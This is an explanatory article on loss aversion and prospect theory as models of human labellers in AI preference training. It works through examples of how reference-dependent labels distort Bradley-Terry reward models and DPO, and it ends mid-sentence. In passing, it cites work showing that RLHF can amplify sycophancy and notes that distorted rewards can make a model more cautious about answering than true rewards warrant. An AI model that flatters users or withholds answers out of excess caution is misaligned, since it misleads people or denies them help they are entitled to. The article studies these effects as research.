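# Loss aversion and prospect theory as models of human preference data in AI alignment

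## Random-utility models and prospect theory

Loss aversion is people's tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It is one part of prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. Both ideas come from experiments with money, but they are also relevant to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers train language models partly on human judgements of their output, and the usual method of turning those judgements into a training signal is based on a theory of how people choose.

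That built-in theory is a random-utility model, in which each option has a fixed value for the person choosing, random noise is added to each value, and the person picks the option with the highest total. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, perhaps what they already have or what they expected, so the same outcome can count as either. If the people who judge a language model's outputs do this, the scores that developers infer from those judgments may be distorted. In some cases, no single set of scores will fit the choices.

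### From labels to a trained model

Preference training begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. A labeller, a person who compares, rates or approves model outputs for training, reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods, describes variants of this procedure. Some interfaces have the labeller rate how much better the chosen answer is. The AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie in its early work, but its researchers reduced each response to a binary signal before fitting a reward model to it. Many consumer products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Lambert also points out that labellers choose only among the answers shown, all of which may be wrong. AI models also supply some labels, in a proportion that is unknown for the latest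 systems.

The developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number in place of text. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, the paper that adapted prospect theory into a training method, give the standard recipe as their starting point. Write r(x, y) for the number that the reward model assigns to answer y to prompt x. For each labelled pair, the quantity to make small is

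loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. A pair on which the preferred answer already leads by 3 points adds only 0.05 to the loss. A tie adds 0.69, and a pair that the reward model ranks the wrong way round by 3 points adds 3.05. Fitting therefore consists mostly of pushing apart the pairs that the reward model has wrong or nearly level.

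In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average score. Left alone, this would exploit every flaw in the reward model, which is only a stand-in for human judgement, and could end in ungrammatical text that happens to score well. So the developers keep a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage, the reference model, and charge the trained copy for moving away from it. The trained copy maximises

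average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over answers that the trained model writes. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-training methods, gives the exact solution to this problem. The optimal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The size of a reward difference therefore matters as well as its sign. With β at 0.1, a spurious reward gap of 0.2 between two equally good answers multiplies the odds of one against the other by e², or about 7.4. A bias in the labels can change what the model writes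 even if it leaves the ranking of answers intact.

The same solution is the basis of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which does without a separate reward model. Read backwards, the solution expresses the reward of an answer in terms of the two language models: it equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give the answer, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That logarithm is the implied reward. Two answers to one prompt share the extra term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the reward-model loss above becomes a loss on the language model itself:

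DPO loss = −log σ( β·log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β·log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Here π is the probability of an answer, given the prompt, under the trained model, and π_ref is its probability under the reference model. DPO removes a stage of the process but keeps the assumption about labellers, because it still models the probability that they prefer one answer to another as a logistic function of the difference in rewards.

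### One score plus noise

The assumption has a name, the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. In the form that is most useful here, the chance that a labeller chooses answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = σ( b × [r(A) − r(B)] )

The number b, or choice sharpness, measures how reliably the labeller picks the better answer. If A is better by one point, a labeller with b = 0.2 picks A 55% of the time, one with b = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with b = 3 picks it 95% of the time. At b = 0 the labeller chooses at random. Many papers call b the rationality parameter and write it as β, which is easy to confuse with the unrelated β in the DPO loss.

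Labels alone cannot separate b from the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving b leaves every probability unchanged. Standard reward-model training handles this by setting b to 1 and letting the scale of the rewards adjust. For the same reason, a labeller's sharpness and the coefficient β would appear in DPO only as a product. Anything that makes labellers look more or less decisive, including loss aversion, can therefore be mistaken for a change of scale.

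The idea of a fixed value with noise around it is older than the formula. The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. His 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* observes that a person comparing the same two specimens on different days will not always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a most common value, and that the person picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. The proportion of times one specimen beats another then gives the distance between their most common values, in units of the fluctuation. Thurstone used a normal curve for the fluctuations, which is very close in shape to Bradley and Terry's logistic curve.

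R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the same formula in 1959 from a different assumption. He assumed that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available, and the logistic form follows once scores are put on a logarithmic scale. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, developed a version for economists. Each option has a value that depends on its measurable attributes, such as its cost, plus a random part. If the random parts are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, the result is exactly the logistic formula. In a short account for Access Magazine, McFadden credited Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak with the psychology behind it. He also wrote of a distribution of tastes, whereas Thurstone had started with variation in a single judge's responses.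 Preference training pools the choices of many labellers, so its noise term has to cover both lapses of attention and honest disagreement.

Researchers have long known that real preferences violate the model's assumptions. Raheja and Pochhi note that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that preference data can mix labellers who want different things. Prospect theory gives another reason to doubt the model, which applies even to a single labeller with stable preferences.

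### Prospect theory and its three effects

The standard account of risky choice before 1979 was expected utility theory: a person attaches a utility to each final state of wealth, weights it by its probability, and takes the option with the highest sum. Kahneman and Tversky replaced both ingredients. In prospect theory the things that carry value are changes from a reference point, and the weights are distorted versions of the probabilities. The 1979 version transformed each probability separately, which could make a gamble look better than another that beat it outright. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, repaired this by transforming cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount, and extended the theory to gambles with any number of outcomes. They also gave the functions an explicit form and estimated their parameters. For a gain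 or loss x measured from the reference point, the value is

v(x) = x^0.88 if x is zero or more
v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is below zero

The figures are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each completed three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble beside a list of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, then narrowed down the sum at which the student switched. Researchers have long used these figures despite the small sample, and later estimates of the loss-aversion figure vary a good deal.

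The multiplier 2.25, usually written lambda (λ), represents loss aversion, one of two effects in the formula. It is the ratio of a person's sensitivity to a loss to their sensitivity to a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman saw loss aversion most directly in bets at even odds. The median student wanted a possible gain of $101 to risk losing $50, and $202 to risk losing $100.

Another comparison in the same experiment shows that the reference point is responsible for the two-to-one asymmetry. Students had to make two bets equally attractive, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first bet was to lose $20 or win $50, and the second was to lose $50 or win an amount the student chose. The median answer was $112, so an extra $30 of possible loss took an extra $62 of possible gain to offset. The experimenters then added $70 to every outcome they had fixed, so the first bet was to win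 $50 or $120 and the second was to win $20 or an amount the student chose. The median answer was $149, so a $30 reduction in the smaller gain took only $29 more in the larger one to offset. The only difference was that no outcome was a loss any more, and the asymmetry disappeared.

The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, which means each further dollar of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. Doubling a gain, for example, multiplies its value by only 1.84. This makes people cautious over gains, since a sure $50 has a value of 31.3 while an even chance of $100 or nothing has a value of 28.8. The same curve makes people gamble over losses, because an even chance of losing $100 or nothing hurts less than a certain loss of $50. Loss aversion affects neither preference, because λ doesn't apply to gains, and when every outcome is a loss it multiplies both sides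 of the comparison and cancels.

Probability weighting is the third effect, and it sits outside the value function. Tversky and Kahneman described it with

w(p) = p^γ / [ p^γ + (1 − p)^γ ]^(1/γ)

and found a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With the first figure, a 5% chance of winning counts as if it were 13%, and a 95% chance as if it were 79%. In the experiment the median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payout. In gambles with many outcomes the cumulative version gives extra weight to the extremes, the rare best and rare worst results, and less to those in the middle.

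Together, the weights and the value function produce a fourfold pattern in which people avoid risk when gains are likely or losses are unlikely, and seek risk when losses are likely or gains are unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern. Buying lottery tickets and buying insurance both fit this pattern, but loss aversion doesn't explain either of them.

Papers on alignment often blur these effects, usually by using "loss aversion" to mean any dislike of risk. Ethayarajh and colleagues define λ and the exponent correctly and separately, but they introduce loss aversion with a gamble whose possible outcomes are both gains, so λ has no effect if outcomes are measured from zero. They leave out probability weighting on the grounds that people do not see the full probability distribution of a language model's outputs. This is reasonable for a labeller who compares two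 finished answers. It also means that much of what prospect theory explains about gambling does not apply to ordinary labelling, because it depends on w.

### The effects in a single gamble

A gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 pays 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = $60 on average. A person who cared only about averages would trade it for any sure sum above $60, but not for less.

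Under the 1992 value function with undistorted probabilities, a gain of $100 has a value of 100^0.88, or 57.5, and a loss of $100 has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or −129.5. The gamble's value is 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5, or 20.1, the same as that of a sure gain of 20.1^(1/0.88), or about $30. Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity together make the gamble worth about half its expected value of $60 to this person.

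Switching the effects on one at a time shows how unequal their shares are.

| Effects included | Sure amount judged equal to the gamble |
|---|---|
| None | $60 |
| Diminishing sensitivity only | $56 |
| Loss aversion only | $35 |
| Probability weighting only | $35 |
| Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity | $30 |
| All three | $2 |

Diminishing sensitivity hardly matters in this gamble. Loss aversion and probability weighting each lower its value by about $25 when they act alone. Loss aversion makes the loss count for more, while probability weighting treats the 80% chance of winning as 61% and the 20% chance of losing as 26%. An experimenter who knew only that someone would swap this gamble for $35 could not tell which of the two was responsible. When both operate, the gamble is worth almost nothing, because the loss counts for more and is also treated as more likely.

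### Where the two theories part

Prospect theory in either version has no noise in it. It assigns each option a value, and the person takes the option with the higher value, every time. Actual people do not behave like that, as its inventors knew. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of their gambles in different sessions, the correlation between the students' valuations on successive occasions averaged only 0.55, and they called individual choices "quite noisy". To predict how often people will choose an option, a researcher has to bolt a choice rule onto the theory. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho did so in 1991 when they fitted the weighting function to choice proportions from several earlier studies, and the rule they picked was the logistic one:

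P(A over B) = σ( b × [V(A) − V(B)] )

Replacing the reward r in the Bradley-Terry model with V, the value that prospect theory gives each option, produces a prospect-theory model of noisy choice. Both models can have as much noise as the data require, and they differ in whether the chooser compares options by r or by V. The usual contrast, in which random-utility models describe noisy choosers and prospect theory describes biased ones, is therefore misleading.

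Varying the sure amount offered against the gamble above helps distinguish noise from loss aversion, because noise changes the slope of the curve relating the sure amount to the chance of taking the gamble, while loss aversion moves its halfway point. A person who values gambles at their average payoff but chooses noisily takes this one half the time when the sure amount is $60, and more noise only flattens the curve around that point. For a person with the 1992 value function and undistorted probabilities, the halfway point is about $30, however steep the curve. The test relies on knowing where the halfway point would be without loss aversion, which an experimenter can calculate from the gamble's dollar amounts. It is much harder to run on labellers because the true quality of a chatbot's answer is unknown.

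How seriously loss aversion departs from a random-utility model depends on the reference point. Suppose first that the labeller judges every answer against the same fixed standard. Three answers sit one point below that standard, exactly at it, and one point above. For a loss-averse labeller with λ = 2.25, their values are −2.25, 0 and 1. With b = 1, this labeller prefers the middle answer to the worst 90% of the time, and the best to the middle 73% of the time, though the underlying steps are equal. Each answer still has one fixed score, so this is a random-utility model, and a Bradley-Terry reward model can fit the labels without error. The reward model recovers the scores after loss aversion has stretched the lower half of the scale, and the fit would not reveal the stretching.

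A reference point that moves with the options on offer can stop one score per answer from fitting the labels, depending on how it moves. Suppose the labeller takes the midpoint between the two answers as the reference point. If the answers are d points apart, the better one is a gain of d/2 and the worse one a loss that counts as 2.25 × d/2, so the difference in value is 1.625 × d. Because every gap grows by the same factor, the labels look exactly like those of an ordinary labeller with sharper judgement, and one score per answer still fits. Adding diminishing sensitivity introduces a small error, because doubling the gap between two answers then multiplies the difference in value by only 1.84, whereas differences between fixed scores have to add up.

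Loss aversion has a much larger effect on choices when answers have more than one quality and the reference point is one of the answers. For example, suppose a labeller compares two replies to a medical question. Reply A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for caution, while reply B scores 1 and 2. The labeller counts gains at face value and losses at 2.25 times face value, and chooses by a logit rule with b = 1. If the reference point is zero on both qualities, A is worth 4 and B is worth 3, so the labeller picks A 73% of the time. Now suppose the reference point is whichever reply the labeller reads first, while the replies and the labeller's tastes stay the same. If the labeller reads A first, B gains one point of caution but loses two points of helpfulness, for a total of 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, and the labeller picks A 97% of the time. If the labeller reads B first, A gains two points of helpfulness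 but loses one point of caution, for a total of 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, and the labeller picks A only 44% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model assigns this pair a single reward difference, r(A) − r(B), which cannot yield both 97% and 44%. A reward model fitted to labels gathered in random order would predict that A wins about 70% of the time. That is close to the 73% from the fixed standard, so the pooled data would look normal even though they misdescribe every individual judgement.

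A third answer can also change the odds between two others by shifting the labeller's standard. If two answers differ only in overall quality, scoring 2 and 1, and the labeller's standard is zero, the odds in favour of the better one are 2.7 to 1. If an answer that scores 3 is shown alongside them and becomes the standard, both original answers become losses, worth −2.25 and −4.5, and the odds between them rise to 9.5 to 1. This violates Luce's rule that such odds do not depend on which other answers are available, and it means that an answer does not keep the same score from one comparison to the next.

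Thurstone recognized in 1927 that how a judge sees one specimen could affect how they see another. He noted that an unusually fine piece of handwriting probably makes the piece beside it look somewhat worse. The simplified forms of his law assume no such influence. He expected the effect to be slight for anything as complex as handwriting, and set it to zero to make the equation easier to work with.

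## What loss-averse labels do to a learned reward

When a loss-averse labeller judges every answer against one fixed standard, a Bradley-Terry reward model can fit the labels exactly, and a short derivation shows what it recovers. Let r(y) be the score that an answer y would have if the labeller gave losses and gains equal weight. This is the answer's true reward. The labeller perceives the value v(r(y)) instead. With choice sharpness set to 1, they choose A over B with probability σ( v(r(A)) − v(r(B)) ). The reward model's loss is smallest when its predicted probability for every pair equals the real one, and two logistic probabilities are equal only if the differences inside them are equal. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, then,

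fitted reward(y) = v(r(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The fitted rewards rank the answers in the same order as the true rewards, because v always rises with r, but the gaps between them change. In the earlier example, the three answers have true rewards of +1, 0 and −1, measured from the labeller's standard, and λ is 2.25. The developers train a language model on the fitted rewards with a penalty coefficient β of 1, starting from a reference model that gives the three answers equal probability. Each answer's probability after training is then proportional to the exponential of its fitted reward.

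| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward | Probability after training on true rewards | Probability after training on fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +1 | +1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Worst | −1 | −2.25 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The worst answer loses about two-thirds of its probability, which is divided between the other two answers without changing the odds between them. The trained model's average true reward rises from 0.58 to 0.68 because it writes fewer bad answers. But its divergence from the reference model is 0.41, compared with the 0.27 that the true rewards would have produced. Average reward minus penalty is 0.28, against 0.31 for a model trained on the true rewards, so the loss-averse labels make the model slightly worse by the developers' own objective.

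Where the labeller's standard lies matters as much as λ. If all three answers exceed it, none is a loss and λ has no effect. If all three fall short, every gap grows by a factor of 2.25 (leaving out diminishing sensitivity), which has the same effect as dividing β by 2.25, and the trained probabilities become 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A labeller who applies one standard to every prompt would therefore push the model harder on prompts where its answers fall below that standard than on prompts where they exceed it.

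### When a correct ranking is not enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that this distortion need not matter, because a reward model only has to recover the true reward up to an increasing transformation, which leaves the best answer unchanged. This is right for a system that writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't hold for training that maximises average reward, because the quality of an answer is often uncertain in advance, and an increasing transformation can change which choice has the highest average.

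A model that is unsure of a fact can either guess or admit that it doesn't know. Suppose a correct guess has a true reward of +1, a wrong one −1, and the admission 0. Leaving the penalty aside, guessing has the higher expected true reward whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Under the fitted rewards, a guess that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − 2.25 × (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 69%. The labeller saw finished answers and knew which were wrong, so only the model faces a gamble, and the stretched scale makes it more cautious than the true rewards would. Some developers would welcome that caution, which is one reason to doubt whether anyone should remove the distortion.

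*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a part that tracks whether people would really accept the output and a spurious part that does not. Training amplifies both, and the paper constructs a two-output case in which training lowers the true acceptance rate. A fixed standard can't produce that result when the model is choosing among answers of known quality. In the three-answer example, the spurious part is −1.25 for the worst answer and zero for the others, so it pushes in the same direction as the true reward. Training can make the answers worse on average only if the distortion depends on something other than quality.

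### Loss aversion without a gamble

The value of 2.25 used so far comes from bets, but a labeller who compares two answers isn't betting. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from the way people judge text. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) provides the better foundation, a separate theory of ordinary consumer choice, where outcomes are certain but options differ in several respects. The person compares each option with a reference option, attribute by attribute, and a disadvantage on one attribute counts for more than an equal advantage on another. A change of reference point can therefore reverse a preference, as it did with the two medical replies above.

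In labelling, the attributes might be detail and accuracy. Let answer A be ahead of answer B by g points on detail and behind by l points on accuracy, with the two qualities equally important. A neutral labeller goes by the net difference, g − l. For a loss-averse labeller with λ = 2.25, the number inside the logistic function is

g − 2.25 × l if B is the reference point
2.25 × g − l if A is the reference point

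With g = 2 and l = 1, these expressions give the same 44% and 97% as the medical replies, against 73% for the neutral labeller. Each expression can be rewritten as 1.625 × (g − l) plus 0.625 × (g + l) if A is the reference point, or minus 0.625 × (g + l) if B is. The first term is the neutral labeller's judgement multiplied by 1.625. The second term causes the swing between 44% and 97%. It is a bonus for the reference answer that grows with how much the answers differ, regardless of which is better.

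This bonus can corrupt the ranking itself. Suppose the reference point is whichever answer the labeller reads first. Compared with answer X, answer Y has one more point of detail and the same accuracy, while answer Z has three more points of detail but two fewer of accuracy. Y and Z are therefore equally good, each one point better than X. The developers collect equal numbers of labels for all three pairs, with the answers in random order, and pool them. The labeller picks Y over X 82% of the time but Z over X only 59% of the time. Between Y and Z, the labeller picks whichever came first 92% of the time, so the pooled labels for that pair split evenly.

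No set of scores fits these three proportions exactly, because Y and Z tie with each other but do not do equally well against X. If X has a score of 0, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.03 for Y and 0.70 for Z. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives Y and Z equal probability, the trained model would write Y about 27 times as often as Z. Even if Z were slightly better than Y, say by 0.1 points, it would still rank below Y. The reward model has learned to give lower scores to answers that trade one quality for another, and higher scores to answers that improve on something without giving anything up. Researchers could check for the cause by recording which answer each labeller reads first.

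Sun and colleagues spell out the assumptions behind Bradley-Terry labels: every answer has a definite true score, each labeller adds a personal bias to each answer's score, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. The second assumption fails in the example because the bonus depends on the pair of answers, not just on the labeller and a single answer. How much a labeller marks Z down depends on which answer is shown beside it.

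When preferences don't fit the logistic form, a fitted reward can point the opposite way from the labellers' average preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves this with four answers divided into two groups. The labellers favour the second group in three of the four cross-group pairs, but in the fourth they favour the first group 98% to 2%. That one pair makes their average log-odds favour the first group, when each pair is weighted by how often the base model would produce it. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward nevertheless gives the first group the lower mean, in line with the other three pairs. The preferences are invented for the proof and have nothing to do with loss aversion, but a labeller also produces very lopsided pairs when the reference point sits on one of the answers.

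### Where a labeller's reference point might come from

The size and even the kind of distortion therefore depend on the reference point, and prospect theory doesn't specify one for a person reading chatbot answers. Zero is an obvious choice in the money experiments, but there are at least three candidates for labelling.

The simplest of these reference points is the first answer read. The person treats it as something they already have and sees the other answer as a set of gains and losses relative to it. The X, Y and Z example assumes this reference point, which damages a Bradley-Terry fit the most.

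A labeller might instead compare both answers with what they expected. Economists took up this idea after Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, which made a person's expectations the reference point. Some evidence suggests that expectations affect labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes that people who compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour judge them in light of what they believe the agent can do. Its human study found that priming shifted people's preferences. The paper suggests that people may have in mind the agent's current performance, similar agents they have met, or an estimate of the best such agents can manage, and any of these could act as a reference point. The study supports the idea that labels depend on a reference point, but it doesn't show that labellers give more weight to falling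 short of it than to exceeding it, because beliefs about ability could shift labels without that asymmetry.

If labellers judge answers against an expected standard, each answer has one score as long as that standard stays fixed. The standard will probably shift if labellers come to expect more as models improve. Two answers one point apart could both beat the standard in an early round of labelling and both fall short of it in a later round, where the same gap would count as 2.25 points. Merging the two rounds would then mix two scales. Ethayarajh and colleagues also raise the possibility that people overweight the outputs they have recently judged when they form an impression of what a model usually writes. In that case, the standard could drift within a single session.

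A recommendation can also serve as the reference point. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker, such as a judge deciding on bail, who receives an algorithm's advice to take a safe or a risky option. The decision-maker weighs a mistake made against the advice more heavily than the same mistake made in line with it. If wrongly releasing and wrongly detaining a defendant are equally bad, the judge should release whenever the risk of a bad outcome is at most 50%. But if a mistake against the advice counts 2.25 times as much, the judge releases only below 31% after advice to detain, and up to 69% after advice to release. The judge therefore follows the algorithm too closely and makes too little use of information the algorithm lacks.

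A labelling interface that displayed a suggested rating or another model's verdict could have the same effect. The labels would partly repeat the suggestion, and the reward model would learn that suggestion as human opinion. McLaughlin and Spiess derive their result from theory, not from an experiment. They give a second reason for it, unrelated to loss aversion, which is that people may fear an audit or a reprimand if they overrule the system and are wrong. Paid labellers could have the same fear if their employers check their labels against a reference answer.

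### What pairwise labels cannot identify

Even perfect data on every pair of answers would not determine which ones the labeller sees as gains and which as losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this in Theorem 4.2 of the current version of their paper. Adding to a reward r(x, y) any amount h(x) that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities or the optimal trained model, since both depend only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt. But it does change the prospect-theoretic values, which in the theorem are σ( β × [r(x, y) − z₀(x)] ), where z₀ is the reference point. With β at 1 and z₀ at zero, rewards of +1, 0 and −1 have values of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. Adding one point to each reward raises the values to 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, so the worst answer is no longer a loss, though the pairwise label probabilities are the same.

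The theorem holds only if the reference point stays fixed when the constant h(x) is added, as the current version of the paper states. This is a substantial restriction. The same paper describes the reference point in its general family of losses as the reward a person expects. If that expectation is an average over the same rewards, it also rises by h(x), so the constant cancels and the values don't change. The theorem therefore applies to a labeller whose standard comes from outside the rewards. In that case, a single label of "good" or "bad" could supply the missing information, because it shows whether an answer is above or below the standard, which a comparison never does.

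The labels are also ambiguous if labellers choose according to their values, as in the three-answer example. They determine v(r) up to a constant, but not v and r separately. For example, a loss-averse labeller with true rewards of +1, 0 and −1 produces the same labels as a neutral labeller who thinks the worst answer is much worse, with true rewards of +1, 0 and −2.25.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is a mild case of a general problem. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour, biases included. An observer who knows the behaviour perfectly must still infer both. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, since a planner can output the observed behaviour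 whatever the reward is.

The usual remedy for such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the pair, and argue that this preference doesn't help. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that a person wants nothing and acts as they do anyway, or that they want exactly to perform each action they perform. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation also gives one that is about as simple, in which the person has the opposite goals and is consistently bad at pursuing them. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because a contrived one could make any explanation short. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they reason that behaviour alone cannot supply.

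Reward modelling works because it makes a strong assumption of this kind, that labellers tend to prefer what is better. This rules out the reversed explanation, in which they prefer what is worse, but leaves uncertainty about how far apart the rewards are. That uncertainty is harder to resolve when labellers differ. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise choices cannot identify a hidden mixture of labeller types, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. A dataset in which only some labellers are loss-averse would have this problem.

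Developers could also accept the ambiguity and plan for it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gather all the rewards that fit the feedback equally well, measure how much the uncertainty could reduce performance, and choose what does best under the least favourable of those rewards. In the guessing example, a developer who knew only that λ was between 1 and 2.25 would know that the right threshold for guessing was between 50% and 69%. More feedback of the same kind may not narrow this range. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a working paper, studies a learner with a limited number of queries and feedback that is misleading in a fraction of situations. Its argument uses two possible worlds whose rewards differ only in those situations.

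### How much a wrong model of the labeller costs

Developers have to assume something about labellers, so it matters how quickly the learned reward worsens as that assumption becomes less accurate. Most research on this concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward from watching someone act, so it applies to labelling only by analogy.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one alarming result and one reassuring one. They measure error in the human model as the divergence between how a person acts and how the system assumes they act. The alarming result is that, in any task with continuous actions, this divergence can be arbitrarily small for some possible person while the inferred reward is badly wrong. Their example of such a person is adversarially constructed to follow the standard model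 except that, for a very small set of possible rewards, the person overweights a tiny range of actions around the observed one by a factor of a billion.

The reassuring result assumes strong log-concavity, which rules out such people. Roughly, this means that if raising some component of the reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the human model. Hong and colleagues tested the relationship with simulated people who misunderstood how their environment worked, cared too much about the near future or were still learning the task. They also collected demonstrations from 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash when playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. In every case the inferred reward improved as the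 assumed model approached the real behaviour.

None of those biases was loss aversion, but loss aversion around a fixed standard follows the same pattern, in which a small bias does little harm. In the three-answer example, the worst answer's score is off by λ − 1, so a labeller with λ = 1.1 causes an error of 0.1 and one with λ = 2.25 causes an error of 1.25. A moving reference point is more harmful because its bonus is proportional to (λ − 1) × (g + l), so even a modest λ can outweigh a small difference in quality if the two answers are very different.

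Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, included a bias modelled on prospect theory. They simulated people with one bias each in small random decision problems with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions. They then measured how much probability an ideal observer put on the true reward after watching each person. The person with the prospect-theory bias replaces a positive reward r with log(1 + r) and a negative reward r with −c × log(1 + |r|), where c is the degree of loss aversion.

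When the observer knew the bias exactly, most biases helped it infer the reward. A short-sighted person may act differently under rewards that would all lead a person with perfect foresight to act the same way, and so reveals more. Prospect bias was the only exception, since the observer never learned more from a person with this bias than from a rational one, whatever the value of c. It is unclear how much of this is due to loss aversion, because the logarithm also compresses large rewards at every value of c. It turns 1 into 0.69 and 4 into only 1.61, so the simulated person isn't rational even at c = 1. A version that was linear on either side of zero would have isolated the effect of loss aversion.

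Chan and colleagues also studied an observer that wrongly assumes the person is rational apart from noise, as Bradley-Terry does. This observer could end up worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still worked better than the standard assumption. That is encouraging for anyone who suspects loss aversion but does not know a labeller's λ. However, their detailed example of the failure involves short-sightedness, and a labeller's choice between two finished answers offers less to misread than a person's planning of a route.

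The alternative is to learn the bias from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan in grid mazes, then used it to infer those people's rewards. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the true reward is known for some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. Averaged over 12 kinds of simulated person, their methods earned between 85% and 90% of the maximum reward. The same network earned 80% when they trained it to model people as noisily rational and 67% when they trained it to model them as perfectly rational.

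For a simulated person with no bias, an exact planning algorithm earned 98% of the maximum reward and the learned planners about 87%, so the network's imprecision could reduce the reward as much as the bias it was meant to correct. The method that had no known rewards to learn from depended on the assumption that people are close to optimal, and it earned almost nothing when the researchers left out the initial training that builds this assumption in. They did not simulate loss aversion. In labelling, the counterpart of their known-reward tasks would be a set of answers whose quality the developers had established independently.

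More recent theory compares training methods when the assumed model of the labeller is wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses γ to measure how far the labels depart from that model. It finds that DPO loses performance at least in proportion to γ, while training through a separate reward model loses at most in proportion to γ², provided the reward model is large enough to absorb the discrepancy. At γ = 0.08, which the paper treats as typical of human labellers, these bounds are about 0.08 and 0.006, ignoring constant factors. In its experiments, the advantage of using a separate reward model disappeared when that model was small.

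A larger reward model would not correct the distortion from a loss-averse labeller with a fixed standard. Such a labeller's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so DPO and a separate reward model would both converge on the values as stretched by loss aversion. Extra capacity would only reproduce those values more accurately.

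## Evidence from choices about money

The λ of 2.25 in the examples so far comes from a 1992 experiment with 25 students, whose choices had no effect on their pay. Brown, Imai and colleagues point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021) that the 1992 paper gave neither a mean nor any measure of how much λ varied among the students. Researchers have since estimated λ hundreds of times. On average they find weaker loss aversion than 2.25 implies, and they disagree about who shows it and when.

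### How experiments measure lambda

Because λ has no effect on choices among gains alone or losses alone, an experiment on risky choice can measure it only with mixed gambles, which offer both a possible gain and a possible loss. The simplest method is to offer a bet at even odds with a fixed loss and to raise the possible gain until the person accepts. At that point the bet is worth exactly as much to the person as no bet, so

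λ = [ w₊(0.5) × gain^α ] / [ w₋(0.5) × loss^α ]

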